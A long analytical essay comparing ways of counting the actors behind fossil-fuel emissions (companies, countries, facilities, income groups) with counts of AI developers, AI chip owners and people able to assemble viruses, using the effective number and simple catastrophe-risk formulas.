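The number of companies in the Carbon Majors database depends more on how it divides up China's coal than on any merger. Until the 2023 update, the database treated all coal mined in China as the output of one national producer. It then split this output among 28 companies, after researchers translated and analyzed Chinese industry reports. It also split coal output in Russia and four other countries by company.

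The 28 Chinese companies accounted for about 20% of the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions in 2024. If they still counted as one producer, 18 producers would account for half of these emissions, instead of 33. The split didn't cause the fall in this number since 2019, because the data on the separate companies go back to 2005. But it does mean that older figures can't be compared with newer ones.

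The best-known of the older figures is that 57 producers were behind 80% of emissions from 2016 to 2022. Smithsonian Magazine reported it under the headline *80 Percent of Global CO2 Emissions Come From Just 57 Companies*, but the 57 included whole countries. In 2024, it took all 166 producers in the database to reach 80%. Most of the difference comes from dividing national coal industries into companies, some of which are too small for the database to include, rather than from fossil fuel production becoming less concentrated.

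Totals since the Industrial Revolution show the same effect. InfluenceMap traces over half of all fossil carbon dioxide emitted since 1750 to 81 companies. If national producers are included, adding up its published shares shows that only about 30 producers account for over half, largely because the former Soviet Union and China's coal industry before 2005 together account for 11.6% of the total.

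China's cement industry appears in the annual figures as a single national producer with 2.46% of emissions, but InfluenceMap leaves it out when counting companies. Including it would reduce the number of producers responsible for half of emissions from 33 to 30.

### How state-owned companies count

Carbon Majors classifies a company as state-owned if a government controls more than half of its shares. In 2024, 70 such companies accounted for 53.4% of the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions, compared with 23.7% for 94 investor-owned companies. The ten largest companies were all state-owned.

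The database counts each state-owned company separately, even if the same government owns several. For example, it counts Gazprom and Rosneft as two companies, though Russia controls both. Grouping the companies behind half of emissions by government would reduce their number to about 15, a dozen governments plus ExxonMobil, Chevron and Shell.

Either state-owned companies or the governments that own them can reasonably be counted as the actors. Governments appoint the heads of these companies and can order them to produce more or less, which is a reason to count governments. But provincial governments own several of the big Chinese coal companies, and a province that depends on mining may resist what Beijing wants, so counting China as one actor may overstate central control.

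### The claim that 100 companies cause 71% of emissions

An earlier version of the same database produced a widely repeated climate statistic. In the press release *New report shows just 100 companies are source of over 70%* (July 2017), the environmental disclosure charity CDP announced that 100 fossil fuel producers were "linked to 71% of industrial greenhouse gas emissions since 1988". People often shorten this to "100 companies cause 71% of emissions", which is wrong or misleading in several ways.

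According to the methods report by CDP (2017), the figure covers 1988 to 2015 as a whole, so it does not measure the share for any single year or for the last decade. It includes carbon dioxide and methane from industrial sources but not emissions from farming and deforestation. The producers also include states such as China and Russia, as Full Fact's *Are 100 companies causing 71% of carbon emissions?* points out. China's coal industry alone accounted for about 14% of the industrial total, a fifth of the 100 producers' combined share.

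About 90% of the emissions attributed to the 100 producers came from customers burning their fuel in cars, power plants, factories and homes. Customers therefore account for roughly 64 of the 71 percentage points, and the producers' own operations for about 7. The biggest misunderstanding of the figure is that the companies emitted the full 71% themselves, which wrongly counts most of the world's driving and heating as their own activity.

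CDP's wording was accurate, since "linked to" doesn't imply blame. CDP also found that 25 producers accounted for more than half of industrial emissions over the period. That is fewer than the 32 in 2024, but CDP again counted China's coal as one producer.

### Three countries

Counting the countries where people burn the fuel gives the smallest number of actors behind half of emissions. According to the 2025 edition of the Global Carbon Budget, an annual estimate by an international team of scientists, China produced about 32% of fossil carbon dioxide emissions in 2024, the United States 13% and India 8%. Together, these three countries produced 53%.

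It will very likely be three in 2026 as well. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports the newest edition's projection that fossil emissions will fall 0.9% in China and 1.3% in the United States but rise 4.4% in India. These changes nearly cancel out. The world total is projected to fall about 0.4%, to 38.2 billion tonnes.

Counting other sources of emissions would raise the number of countries needed to pass half the total from three to four. Land use, mainly deforestation and peat fires, should add about 5.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026. If the three largest emitters emitted nothing from land use, their share of all carbon dioxide emissions would be about 47%. In the European Commission's EDGAR database, which includes methane and other gases but not land use, China accounts for about 29% of greenhouse gas emissions in 2024, the United States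 11%, India 8% and Russia 5%. The first three total just under half, and adding Russia brings the total above half.

Countries are a natural unit to count because they make laws and sign treaties. But they differ so much in size that the number of countries producing half of emissions is hard to interpret. India is the third-largest emitter mainly because it has about 1.4 billion people, and its emissions per person are well below the world average. If India were 20 separate countries with the same total emissions, the number of countries producing half would rise.

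### Power plants and other facilities

Some researchers count the sites that release emissions. Grant, Zelinka and Mitova (2021), in *Reducing CO2 emissions by targeting the world's hyper-polluting power plants*, studied about 29,000 plants that burned fossil fuels in 2018. The 5% with the highest emissions produced 73% of all carbon dioxide from electricity generation.

Five percent of 29,000 plants is 1,450. If these had all emitted the same amount, about 1,000 of them would have produced half of all emissions from electricity. The largest emit more than the others, so 1,000 is an upper limit. Electricity accounts for only about 40% of fossil carbon dioxide emissions, so all the world's power plants together produce less than half of the fossil total.

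Climate TRACE, a coalition that estimates emissions from satellite images and other data, covers many more kinds of facility, including oil fields and steel mills. In its 2022 release, the 500 largest sources produced 14% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2021. If other sources emitted as much as the average of those 500, about 1,800 sources would produce half of the world's emissions. The true number must be larger, because every source after the first 500 is smaller. The world total also includes emissions from cars and home boilers, which are spread over hundreds of millions of machines.

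Facilities are much easier to regulate than their number suggests, because each has an address and an operator, and owners can't easily move them. Grant and colleagues estimated that changes at the most polluting power plants could cut emissions from electricity by 17% to 49%, depending on whether the plants became more efficient, switched fuels or captured their carbon dioxide.

### People by income

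*Global carbon inequality over 1990–2019* (Chancel, 2022) attributes emissions to individuals by combining data on income and wealth within each country with estimates of the emissions behind what people buy and invest in. In 2019, the top 10% of emitters accounted for 48% of global greenhouse gas emissions, and the bottom half of the world's population accounted for 12%.

Slightly more than 10% of people must therefore account for half of emissions. The middle 40% of people accounted for 40% of emissions, so each 1% of people in that group averaged 1% of emissions. Getting from 48% to 50% would take at most another 2% of the population, and probably less, because the people just below the top 10% emit more than the rest of the middle group. That gives between 10% and 12% of the world's population, or between 780 million and 930 million people.

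Nobody measures individual emissions, so this number is less reliable than the others. It depends on assumptions about how emissions rise with income and on who a factory's emissions are assigned to. Chancel assigns part of them to the factory's investors, and he found that most of the emissions of the top 1% came from their investments. Assigning them all to customers would spread emissions more evenly, and the number of people behind half of them would rise.

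*High-income groups disproportionately contribute to climate extremes worldwide* (Schöngart, Nicholls and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much warming each income group caused. It attributes about two-thirds of the warming since 1990 to the richest 10% of people in the world and a fifth to the richest 1%. These figures cover three decades of warming instead of one year of emissions, so they can't replace Chancel's in a count. But both sets of figures indicate that the largest emitters include a great many people, some of whom aren't rich by American standards.

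| Unit | Emissions counted | Number behind half |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Fossil carbon dioxide, 2024 | 3 |
| Countries | Greenhouse gases without land use, 2024 | 4 |
| Fuel producers, with state-owned ones grouped by government | Fossil and cement carbon dioxide, 2024 | About 15 |
| Fuel producers, with China's coal as one | Fossil and cement carbon dioxide, 2024 | 18 |
| Companies that produce fuel or cement | Fossil and cement carbon dioxide, 2024 | 32 by InfluenceMap's count, 33 from its published shares |
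| Power plants | Carbon dioxide from electricity, 2018 | At most 1,000 |
| Facilities of all kinds | Greenhouse gases, 2021 | More than 1,800 |
| People | Greenhouse gases, 2019 | 780–930 million |

### Whether other producers would fill the gap

All of these counts describe who is connected to emissions now, but they don't show what would happen if one of those actors stopped. The oil industry tends to stress demand. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, said at a White House meeting that his product "will be in demand for many, many, many decades to come", Inside Climate News reported. Tzeporah Berman, who campaigns for a treaty to phase out fossil fuels, blames a small group of powerful companies that she says are sabotaging climate action.

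The usual objection to counting producers is that if one stopped producing, others would replace it. In Inside Climate News' *Analysts Expect More Oil and Gas Mergers*, Gabe Malek of Stanford Law School says of the big Western oil companies, "If they’re not producing those barrels of oil, somebody else will." The five largest of these companies meet only about 8% of world oil demand, so they have many competitors.

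Replacement is rarely complete, though. When one producer withholds a barrel, the price rises a little. Other producers respond by pumping more, and consumers respond by using less. In a simple model of the market:

fall in world consumption per barrel withheld = D / (D + S)

When a producer withholds a barrel of oil, the price rises, so consumers use less and other producers pump more. If these two responses are equal, world consumption falls by half a barrel. The producer's own emissions fall by a full barrel's worth, so the drop in its database entry overstates the benefit.

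Erickson and Lazarus (2014) estimated this effect for Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline for Canadian oil. They found that each additional barrel produced would raise world consumption by about 0.6 barrels. By the same reasoning, leaving a barrel in the ground would cut consumption by about 0.6 barrels, because other producers would replace the remaining 0.4.

In 2026 the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, an outlet for several of the largest producers, and interrupted far more supply than any company could withhold. Carbon Brief reports that oil emissions are set to fall 1.9% for the year, with declines in every major region. Other producers evidently couldn't replace all the lost supply. Coal emissions still rose slightly, and total fossil emissions are projected to fall by so little that they could still increase slightly.

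The closure was sudden, and replacing the lost supply takes time. In September, Beer (2026) already reported in *Climate Emissions from Fossil Fuels Set to Fall in 2026* that a glut of oil and gas was approaching, which would lower prices and encourage people to burn more. So the drop in 2026 is good evidence that a large cut in supply reduces emissions in the short run, but poor evidence of how much a permanent cut would reduce them.

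ExxonMobil warns investors that restricting supply without a matching fall in demand could bring volatile prices, much higher prices and energy shortages. The company has an obvious interest in this argument, but the economic harms are real. They don't imply that emissions would stay the same, though, because higher prices make people use less energy.

Replacement is most complete when a company sells a mine or an oil field instead of closing it. Gözlügöl and Ringe (2024) describe how firms with net-zero plans pass such assets to owners who face less pressure from investors and regulators. The emissions are then attributed to the buyer instead of the seller. If the buyer is too small for the Carbon Majors database, they drop out of the count even though the field is still producing.

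Something like this may have happened with coal. Carbon Majors found that between 2015 and 2022, emissions from coal production fell 28% for investor-owned companies but rose 29% for state-owned companies and 19% for national producers. World coal consumption grew by almost 8% over the same period, so the investors' withdrawal didn't reduce the total. The figures don't show that state-owned mines expanded because the investors left, since demand in Asia was rising anyway.

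### Whether cuts by users would last

Replacement is just as much of a problem for people who use fuel. If a driver stops buying gasoline, the price falls slightly, which encourages others to buy more and producers to pump less. In the same simple model, each barrel a consumer forgoes cuts world consumption by S / (D + S) barrels. This effect and the effect of withholding a barrel add up to one, so if withholding a barrel cuts consumption by 0.6 barrels, forgoing one cuts it by only 0.4.

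The model leaves out a lot, including producers such as Saudi Arabia that adjust output to influence the price. But it does show that the objection can't apply only to blaming producers. Someone who thinks other companies would replace nearly all of ExxonMobil's oil should expect cuts in demand to be very effective, and someone who thinks other drivers would use whatever one driver saves should favor restricting supply.

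How much emissions fall when a coal plant closes depends on what replaces its power. They hardly change if another coal plant runs for longer to meet demand, but they fall by nearly the closed plant's full emissions if wind or solar power fills the gap. The Global Carbon Budget found that growth in solar, wind and electric vehicles now offsets about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add, according to Carbon Brief.

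A country that cuts its own emissions can raise emissions elsewhere. If it taxes carbon heavily, some of its steel and cement production may move abroad. Its lower demand for coal and oil would also make them cheaper for everyone else. Neither effect is likely to cancel the cut when a country as large as China acts, because few other places could quickly take over so much of its industry.

The richest 10% of people could together reduce emissions by flying and driving less. But one person's restraint makes almost no difference to the total, and nobody can negotiate with 800 million people. Governments can reach them through taxes and product standards, so states are again the actors to count.

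### Those who finance and those who permit

Banks and investors are harder to count than producers because a loan doesn't translate into a fixed number of tonnes of emissions. An oil field may get money from a dozen lenders, from shareholders and from its owner's past profits. There is no agreed rule for dividing the field's emissions among them, so there is no meaningful count of how many financiers are behind half of emissions.

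Lenders are also fairly easy to replace. If one bank refuses to fund a project, another can lend instead, perhaps at a higher interest rate. ExxonMobil does list campaigns to make financing scarcer or more expensive among its business risks, but large producers don't always need to borrow. ExxonMobil bought Pioneer with its own shares, so no bank could have stopped the deal by withholding a loan. State-owned companies, which account for more than half of the world's fossil emissions, can often rely on their governments for funding.

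Governments are arguably the hardest actors to replace, at least within their own borders. If Saudi Arabia stopped issuing drilling permits, no other government could open Saudi oil fields. Other governments could allow more drilling at home, which would replace some of the lost supply, but new fields take years to develop and some countries have little oil left to develop.

The Production Gap Report of 2025, cited by InfluenceMap, found that governments plan to produce more than twice as much fossil fuel in 2030 as is consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C. The excess was largest for coal, at 500%, compared with 92% for gas and 31% for oil.

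At the UN climate summit in Brazil in November 2025, more than 80 countries supported a plan to move away from fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and India were among those that blocked it. Most of the governments best placed to limit production also own it. Of the 20 largest producers in the Carbon Majors database, 17 belong to countries that opposed the plan, according to Inside Climate News.

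## Applying one definition of a capable actor to all three fields

Each headline count follows the evidence available in its field: finished models in AI, training and skill in biology, and fuel production in climate policy. A fair comparison needs one question that fits all three fields, and three versions of it are worth trying:

- Record: who has already done it?
- Ability: who could do it within a year, with resources they control?
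- Half: what is the smallest group that accounts for half of the total?

The table applies these definitions to six acts because each of the three fields contains acts of very different difficulty. Training a model as large as Grok 4, for instance, takes about 50 times as much compute as training one with 10^25 FLOP.

| Act | Record | Ability | Half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model with at least 10^25 FLOP | 12 developers | Probably a few dozen organizations | 3 developers, of the models on Epoch AI's list |
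| Train a model as large as Grok 4 | 1 publicly known | 7 organizations, probably about 11 | 3 companies, of AI chips owned |
| Assemble a known virus | Unknown | About 5,000 people, or 1,250–20,000 | Makes no sense |
| Enhance a potential pandemic pathogen | At least 2 groups, perhaps a few dozen | Unknown | Makes no sense |
| Emit carbon dioxide | Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone | 3 countries, 33 companies or 780–930 million people |
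| Cause all of climate change alone | 0 | 0 | Makes no sense |

Both AI entries in the last column are three, but Google is the only company in both groups. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list. Google, Microsoft and Amazon own about 55% of the world's AI chips. The phrase "the companies behind half of AI" is therefore unclear unless it specifies models or chips.

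### Where the definitions fail

Twelve developers have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, but only 7 to 11 organizations could train one as large as Grok 4. The second count is smaller only because a model that large is harder to train. At Grok 4's cost per operation, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $10 million and occupy about 2,300 H100s for three months. Probably a few dozen organizations could manage that, though this is a guess. More actors can usually do a given thing than have done it, because most of those that have done it can do it again. Inflection, which has lost most of its staff, is an exception.

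The estimate of 7 to 11 organizations assumes a three-month training run, but the one-year deadline allows a longer one. An organization that trained for nine months would need about 38,000 H100s instead of 114,000, so the actual number of organizations able to build frontier AI could be closer to the 17 that have the staff.

For emissions, the record definition fails because nearly everyone has burned some fuel or bought something that required it. The usual remedy is a threshold, as in AI. Sixteen countries each emitted at least 1% of the world's fossil carbon dioxide in 2024, according to the country shares in EDGAR's *2025 report* (2025). Eighteen companies each produced at least 1%, according to InfluenceMap's shares. These counts are much more useful than eight billion, but the 1% threshold is arbitrary, and a 0.5% threshold would give 30 countries and 40 companies.

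Past work is also a poor guide to who could assemble a virus. A search of published papers could identify many of the scientists who have done it, but it would miss everyone who has the skill and has never had a reason to use it. Esvelt's estimate is meant to include those people.

The half definition doesn't fit pathogens at all, because the ability to assemble a virus isn't a total that people hold shares of. Stopping half of the world's emissions would leave only the other half, but if 2,500 of Esvelt's 5,000 people forgot their training, each of the remaining 2,500 could still assemble a virus.

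### Contributing and acting alone

Climate damage grows with total emissions, and no single emitter can cause all of it. China is the largest emitter, with 33% of fossil carbon dioxide according to EDGAR. If every other country stopped burning fuel and China's emissions stayed the same, fossil carbon dioxide would build up about a third as fast. Saudi Aramco, the largest company, accounts for 4.28%.

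A company too small to cause climate change on its own can still emit enough to cause particular disasters. InfluenceMap cites research by Quilcaille and colleagues, who in 2025 linked heatwaves to the emissions of individual fuel producers. They found that the emissions from any one of the 14 largest companies were enough to cause more than 50 past heatwaves that would otherwise have been virtually impossible.

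Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued a much smaller contributor, the energy company RWE, over the danger that melting glaciers posed to his community. RWE accounts for 0.37% of fossil carbon dioxide emissions since 1750, according to InfluenceMap. A German court dismissed his claim in May 2025 but accepted that a company could, in principle, be liable for climate damage. Actors may therefore be legally responsible even if a count based on ability would exclude them because they could not have caused the harm alone.

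With pathogens, a single actor might be enough to cause a pandemic by releasing a virus capable of it. Esvelt knew of no such virus in 2021, but if one became known, the right measure would simply be the number of people able to assemble it.

AI belongs partly in each category. A single developer might train a system that does enormous damage, and the number of developers is the relevant count for that risk. Other effects, such as electricity use or job losses, build up across many companies and their customers, much as emissions do. Anyone counting AI actors should therefore specify the harm as well as the act. Counting the 12 developers is a sensible starting point for dangers that require a very large training run, but it is a poor way to assess dangers that grow with everyday use.

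### A company that rents its chips

The ability definition depends heavily on what it means to control a resource. Requiring ownership would be too strict, because it would leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three leading developers. Both rent nearly all their chips, which Epoch AI attributes to the cloud companies.

However, they depend on their suppliers. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 from xAI, a rival, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. That is more than Anthropic spent on compute in 2025.

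Whether an actor counts as capable depends mainly on whether it could continue the work after losing one supplier. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.19 million H100s, of which about 500,000 were at Amazon's campus in Indiana. Without that campus it would still have had about 690,000, six times what a three-month run of Grok 4's size requires. The definition therefore includes a company with several suppliers and contracts that outlast the training run, but excludes a start-up that only hopes to rent 114,000 chips next year.

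A data center's owner and its tenant can both count as capable actors, but a count of how many could train at the same time shouldn't credit both with the same chips. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which xAI can't use while Anthropic does. xAI had about 550,000 in its two Memphis data centers at the end of 2025, so without Colossus 1 it would have had about 250,000 left, enough to qualify.

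### A state that could seize a laboratory

Because governments can sometimes order companies to hand over their property, a state might already control every laboratory on its territory. This possibility matters most for China. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, or about a million H100-equivalents. That is enough for eight training runs the size of Grok 4's at once, though public records show few individual Chinese companies that clearly have enough for one.

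But companies own these chips, and Epoch AI stresses that its category does not mean government ownership. A state that wanted to pool them would have to take them from companies using them for other work. It could take over the buildings quickly, but it would also need the engineers. It couldn't easily make them do their best work, and some would leave if they could. Seizure might give the state a capable laboratory within a year, or the state might have the chips but still fail to produce a model.

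The best solution is to count states separately, because adding them to a list of companies would count the same chips and engineers twice. A count of states that could train a frontier model within a year should include the United States and China, provided their companies cooperated. Other states might find enough chips at home. Epoch AI reports that 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025 came from customers in what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain. Staff would probably be harder to find than chips.

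For pathogens and emissions, a state often meets the ordinary definition of a capable actor without seizing anything, because it already controls the laboratories or companies involved. Governments run most BSL-4 laboratories, and state-owned companies are 16 of the 20 largest producers in InfluenceMap's database.

### A scientist who needs an employer's facility

Few biologists own a laboratory. If "resources they control" meant resources they own, Esvelt's 5,000 would fall to nearly zero. Esvelt writes that many of them "presumably" already have access to suitable facilities, but he doesn't estimate how many. If only half did, his calculation would need a third factor:

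2,000,000 × 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/2 = 2,500

As with rented chips, the test is whether the actor could finish the job without anyone else's agreement, not whether they own the laboratory. Someone who works in a laboratory every day and chooses their own experiments needs little further permission. A scientist who is between jobs, or whose employer reviews every project closely, has the skill but would first need access or approval that someone else could refuse.

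An engineer at an AI company also has access to an employer's equipment, but by the same test the capable actor is the company, because the engineer can take part in training a frontier model but can't do it alone. A run of Grok 4's size would have tied up about 7% of OpenAI's chips for three months at the end of 2025, and colleagues would almost certainly have noticed.

### A team that adapts an open model

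Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers improved one of Alibaba's models with 10,750 examples. They relied entirely on Alibaba's earlier work, but they no longer needed the company's permission because they had the model's weights.

The team therefore still counts as able to adapt a capable model, even though it relied on weights that another developer had released, but that doesn't make it able to train one. If Alibaba and every other developer had kept their weights private, the team would have had nothing to start from and probably couldn't have built a replacement within a year.

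A company that uses a model only through the developer's online service may get as much work out of it as a team with its own copy, but the developer can cut off the company's access at any time. That risk may not matter for a harmful act that takes an afternoon. In a project that takes a year, however, the team with its own copy is more secure, so a count of capable actors should include that team first.

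### An oil company that stops while rivals expand

ExxonMobil could cut its production within a year using only resources it controls. How much this would reduce world emissions depends on how its rivals and customers respond.

As a rough calculation, suppose the act is to cut world emissions of fossil carbon dioxide by at least 1%. If nobody replaced the lost fuel, each of the 18 companies with a share above 1% could do it by shutting down. Erickson and Lazarus estimated, for one Canadian pipeline, that each barrel withheld would cut world consumption by about 0.6 barrels. If that ratio held for every fuel, a company would need a share of at least 1.67%, and only ten companies are that large.

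ExxonMobil would drop out, because 60% of its 1.58% is 0.95%. Saudi Aramco would stay in, with a reduction of about 2.6%. The ratio for coal or gas could well be different, so ten is an illustration rather than an estimate. But it shows that, because of how others respond, an actor that could stop producing may still be unable to change the outcome, and so belong in the first count but not the second.

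These cases suggest a workable rule, which is to count an actor as capable if it could complete the act without anything that others could still withhold in time to stop it. If the act is defined by its result, counting capable actors also requires considering how others would respond.

### The effective number

A plain count treats a giant and a minnow alike. The effective number gives more weight to larger actors:

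effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one actor's share of the total, written as a fraction. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how concentrated a market is. Four actors with a quarter each give an effective number of 1 / (4 × 0.25²) = 4. If one of the four has 70% and the others have 10% each, the sum is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52 and the effective number is 1.9, so the total is about as concentrated as if two actors had equal shares.

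In EDGAR's data for 2024, China emitted 33.12% of the world's fossil carbon dioxide, the United States 11.69%, India 7.96% and Russia 5.07%. The squares of these shares are 0.1097, 0.0137, 0.0063 and 0.0026. The squares for all other countries add up to 0.0039, which brings the sum to 0.1362 and makes the effective number, its inverse, 7.3. China alone accounts for four-fifths of the sum. EDGAR does not assign international aviation and shipping, which produce 3.3% of emissions, to any country. Excluding them from total emissions lowers the effective number to 6.9.

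The result is similar for all greenhouse gases in 2025, the newest year available. *Global Greenhouse Gas emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (Gratton, 2026) gives shares of 29.5% for China, 11.1% for the United States and 8.3% for India. Those three shares alone limit the effective number to at most 9.4, and the remaining countries would lower it slightly. The three add up to 48.9%, so a fourth country is still needed to pass half.

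Companies' emissions are spread far more widely. Saudi Aramco's share of 4.28% squared is only 0.0018. Adding the squares for all 164 companies in InfluenceMap's 2024 data gives about 0.0119, so the effective number is about 84. Including China's cement industry as a single producer lowers it to about 80.

The database covers about four-fifths of the world's emissions, but the missing producers hardly affect the effective number. If 200 more producers each had a 0.1% share, the squares of their shares would add just 0.0002 to the sum, and the effective number would fall by only one or two. It would be a more serious mistake to calculate each company's share of the emissions in the database instead of the world's, because that would cut the effective number from 84 to about 50.

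### Ownership of AI chips

For AI chips, Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports Epoch AI's figures for the five largest owners. Epoch AI's documentation adds CoreWeave and xAI. The shares below assume a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% | 0.0625 |
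| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17.5% | 0.0306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 0.0156 |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11.3% | 0.0127 |
| Oracle | 1 million | 5% | 0.0025 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4.3% | 0.0018 |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 2.8% | 0.0008 |
| Total | 15.65 million | 78% | 0.1265 |

The effective number is 1 / 0.1265, or 7.9, if the remaining 22% belongs to many small owners. Epoch AI doesn't know exactly how that part is divided. If a single owner held all of it, the effective number would be 5.8. The actual number is probably close to 7.9, since the remainder includes dozens of smaller cloud companies and all the Chinese buyers.

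A calculation based on who uses the chips would give a different answer, but the data are too incomplete to make one. The five developers whose use Epoch AI has estimated account for less than half of the world's working AI compute, and nobody has estimated who uses the rest. Use could become concentrated quickly. In an example from Epoch AI, if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% and their compute grew a third faster each year than the world's, they would have about 80% within five years. If each had 40%, the effective number would fall to about 3, however many other users there were.

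### What the effective number adds

| Total divided among actors | Largest share | Number behind half | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil carbon dioxide by country, 2024 | China, 33% | 3 | 7.3 |
| Fossil and cement carbon dioxide by company, 2024 | Saudi Aramco, 4% | 33 | 84 |
| The same, with China's coal as one producer | China's coal, 20% | 18 | 21 |
| AI chips by company, end of 2025 | Google, 25% | 3 | 7.9 |

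The effective number is more stable than a plain count because small actors barely change it. Treating the European Union as one emitter removes 26 countries from the list but lowers the effective number only from 7.3 to 7.2. A researcher therefore doesn't have to decide whether each tiny territory or coal mine belongs on the list.

The drawback of the effective number is that it is very sensitive to the largest actor. Counting China's coal companies as one producer cuts the number of producers behind half of emissions from 33 to 18, but it cuts the effective number by three-quarters, from 84 to 21. Any effective number quoted for fuel producers should therefore come with an explanation of how China's coal was counted.

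The effective number also doesn't show which countries to approach. A diplomat could invite the three countries that produce half of fossil emissions to a meeting, but an effective number of 7.3 doesn't correspond to any particular group of countries. It is more useful for comparing how concentrated two totals are, or for tracking one total's concentration over time.

There is no effective number for the ability to make a dangerous pathogen because there is no total to divide into shares. Giving each of Esvelt's 5,000 people an equal share would only return the original count of 5,000. Weighting the shares by skill would not help, because someone who can barely assemble a virus may do as much damage with it as an expert.

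An effective number of countries calculated from laboratory data would be misleading. Of the 435 institutions that CSET found had published BSL-3 work, 148 were in the United States, 69 in China and 18 in India. The effective number would be about 7, almost the same as for carbon dioxide, but it would measure where scientists publish high-containment research in English. A country with one laboratory would hardly affect it, even if that laboratory did the most dangerous work in the world.

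### Changing the unit and the act separately

Comparing 5,000 biologists with 12 AI developers gives a ratio of more than 400 to one, but the two counts differ in both the unit counted and the act considered. Changing one at a time shows how much each contributes to the ratio.

| Change | AI | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 companies have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP | 5,000 people could assemble most known viruses |
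| Only the act | Probably a few dozen companies could train one | At most a couple of hundred people could assemble one of the hardest viruses |
| Only the unit | Companies in 4 countries have trained one | Unknown number of institutions; 500 if each employed ten of the 5,000 |

Counting companies that could train a frontier model, rather than only those that have, makes the ratio smaller. With 36 companies, for example, it would be about 140 to one. That ratio would still compare companies with people. Grouping the AI companies by country makes the gap look larger, since the 12 are based in only the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia. None of these changes affects how many people know how to train a model or assemble a virus.

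It is fairer to compare organizations that have already done something difficult. Twelve developers have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, between two and a few dozen groups have enhanced a potential pandemic pathogen, and eighteen companies each produce fuel responsible for at least 1% of fossil emissions. The biology range is a guess and the thresholds are arbitrary, but the counts no longer differ enormously, and nobody can say with confidence from this comparison that AI has fewer actors than biology.

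For individuals acting alone, however, the gap is real. Thousands of people might be able to assemble a virus, while close to none could train a model of even 10^25 FLOP without a company behind them. But many thousands of organizations and a good many individuals can probably adapt a model that somebody else has released, though adapting a model and assembling a virus are not equally dangerous.

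AI and climate can be compared more closely, because each has a total that can be divided among companies. The effective number of AI chip owners is 7.9 and that of fuel producers is 84, so chip ownership is about ten times as concentrated. However, companies built up their stock of chips over several years, while the emissions come from a single year's production.

The contrast also holds for countries. The seven largest known chip owners are all American, which gives the United States at least 78% of the world's AI compute by ownership. The effective number of countries is therefore at most 1.6 for AI compute, compared with 7.3 for fossil emissions. American companies keep some of their chips abroad, where other governments have some control over them, so a count by location would be somewhat less concentrated.

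## What the number of actors says about risk and agreement

The risk of a catastrophe depends on how likely each actor who could cause it is to do so, and on whether the actors influence one another. So a catastrophe that 5,000 people could cause isn't necessarily more likely than one that only 12 companies could cause. A small group won't necessarily find it easier to agree either, since its members may want very different things.

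### Independent actors

In the simplest model, N actors each have the same yearly probability p of causing a catastrophe, and none of them affects the others. Each avoids causing it with probability 1 − p, so all of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one causes it is therefore:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| Yearly probability for each actor | Total risk from 12 actors | Total risk from 5,000 actors |
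|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 11.4% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.012% | 4.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0012% | 0.5% |

If p is the same for both groups, the larger group is always riskier. The totals are equal only if each of the 5,000 is about 417 times less dangerous than each of the 12. For example, 12 companies with a probability of 1% each create a total risk of 11.4%, and 5,000 people create the same risk if each has a probability of about 1 in 41,500. The difference could easily be that large, because an AI company uses its abilities every day, while almost none of the people who could assemble a virus will ever try to cause a pandemic.

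*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) used the same formula to estimate how long a civilization would last if some of its members had the means to end it. The median lifetime is about 0.7 / (N × p) years. The table rearranges this to give the highest p at which a civilization would have even odds of surviving a century.

| Actors | Number | Highest yearly probability for each |
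|---|---|---|
| Leaders of the United States and Russia, for nuclear war (Sotos) | 2 | 1 in 290 |
| AI developers on Epoch AI's list | 12 | 1 in 1,700 |
| People who could assemble most known viruses (Esvelt) | 5,000 | 1 in 720,000 |
| Frequent authors of papers on genetic techniques (Sotos) | About 180,000 | 1 in 26 million |

The last row is the number of people who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. Sotos used them as a stand-in for the people who could exploit an unknown future technique. This generous assumption gives 36 times as many people as Esvelt's estimate.

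The formula also assumes that N stays constant. Sotos calculates that if N grew by 1% a year, a median survival time of 600 years would fall to about 190.

Real actors differ in how likely they are to act, which makes the total risk higher than the formula gives. Suppose the average probability among 5,000 people is 1 in 5,000. If everyone has exactly that probability, the total risk is 63%. If one person is certain to act and the others never would, the average is the same but the total risk is 100%.

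Sotos concludes that any spread around the average makes the outlook worse. Differences between actors do raise the total risk, but uncertainty about a probability they all share lowers it. If p is equally likely to be zero for everyone or 2 in 5,000 for everyone, the average is still 1 in 5,000, but the total risk is only 43%.

### How little is known about the probability

*The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) applied the formula to laboratories working on bird flu that spreads between mammals. American records covering 2,044 laboratory-years from 2004 to 2010 showed four laboratory infections that staff had failed to detect or report, which gives a probability of about 0.2% per laboratory per year. At that rate, the chance of at least one escape from ten laboratories over ten years is 18%.

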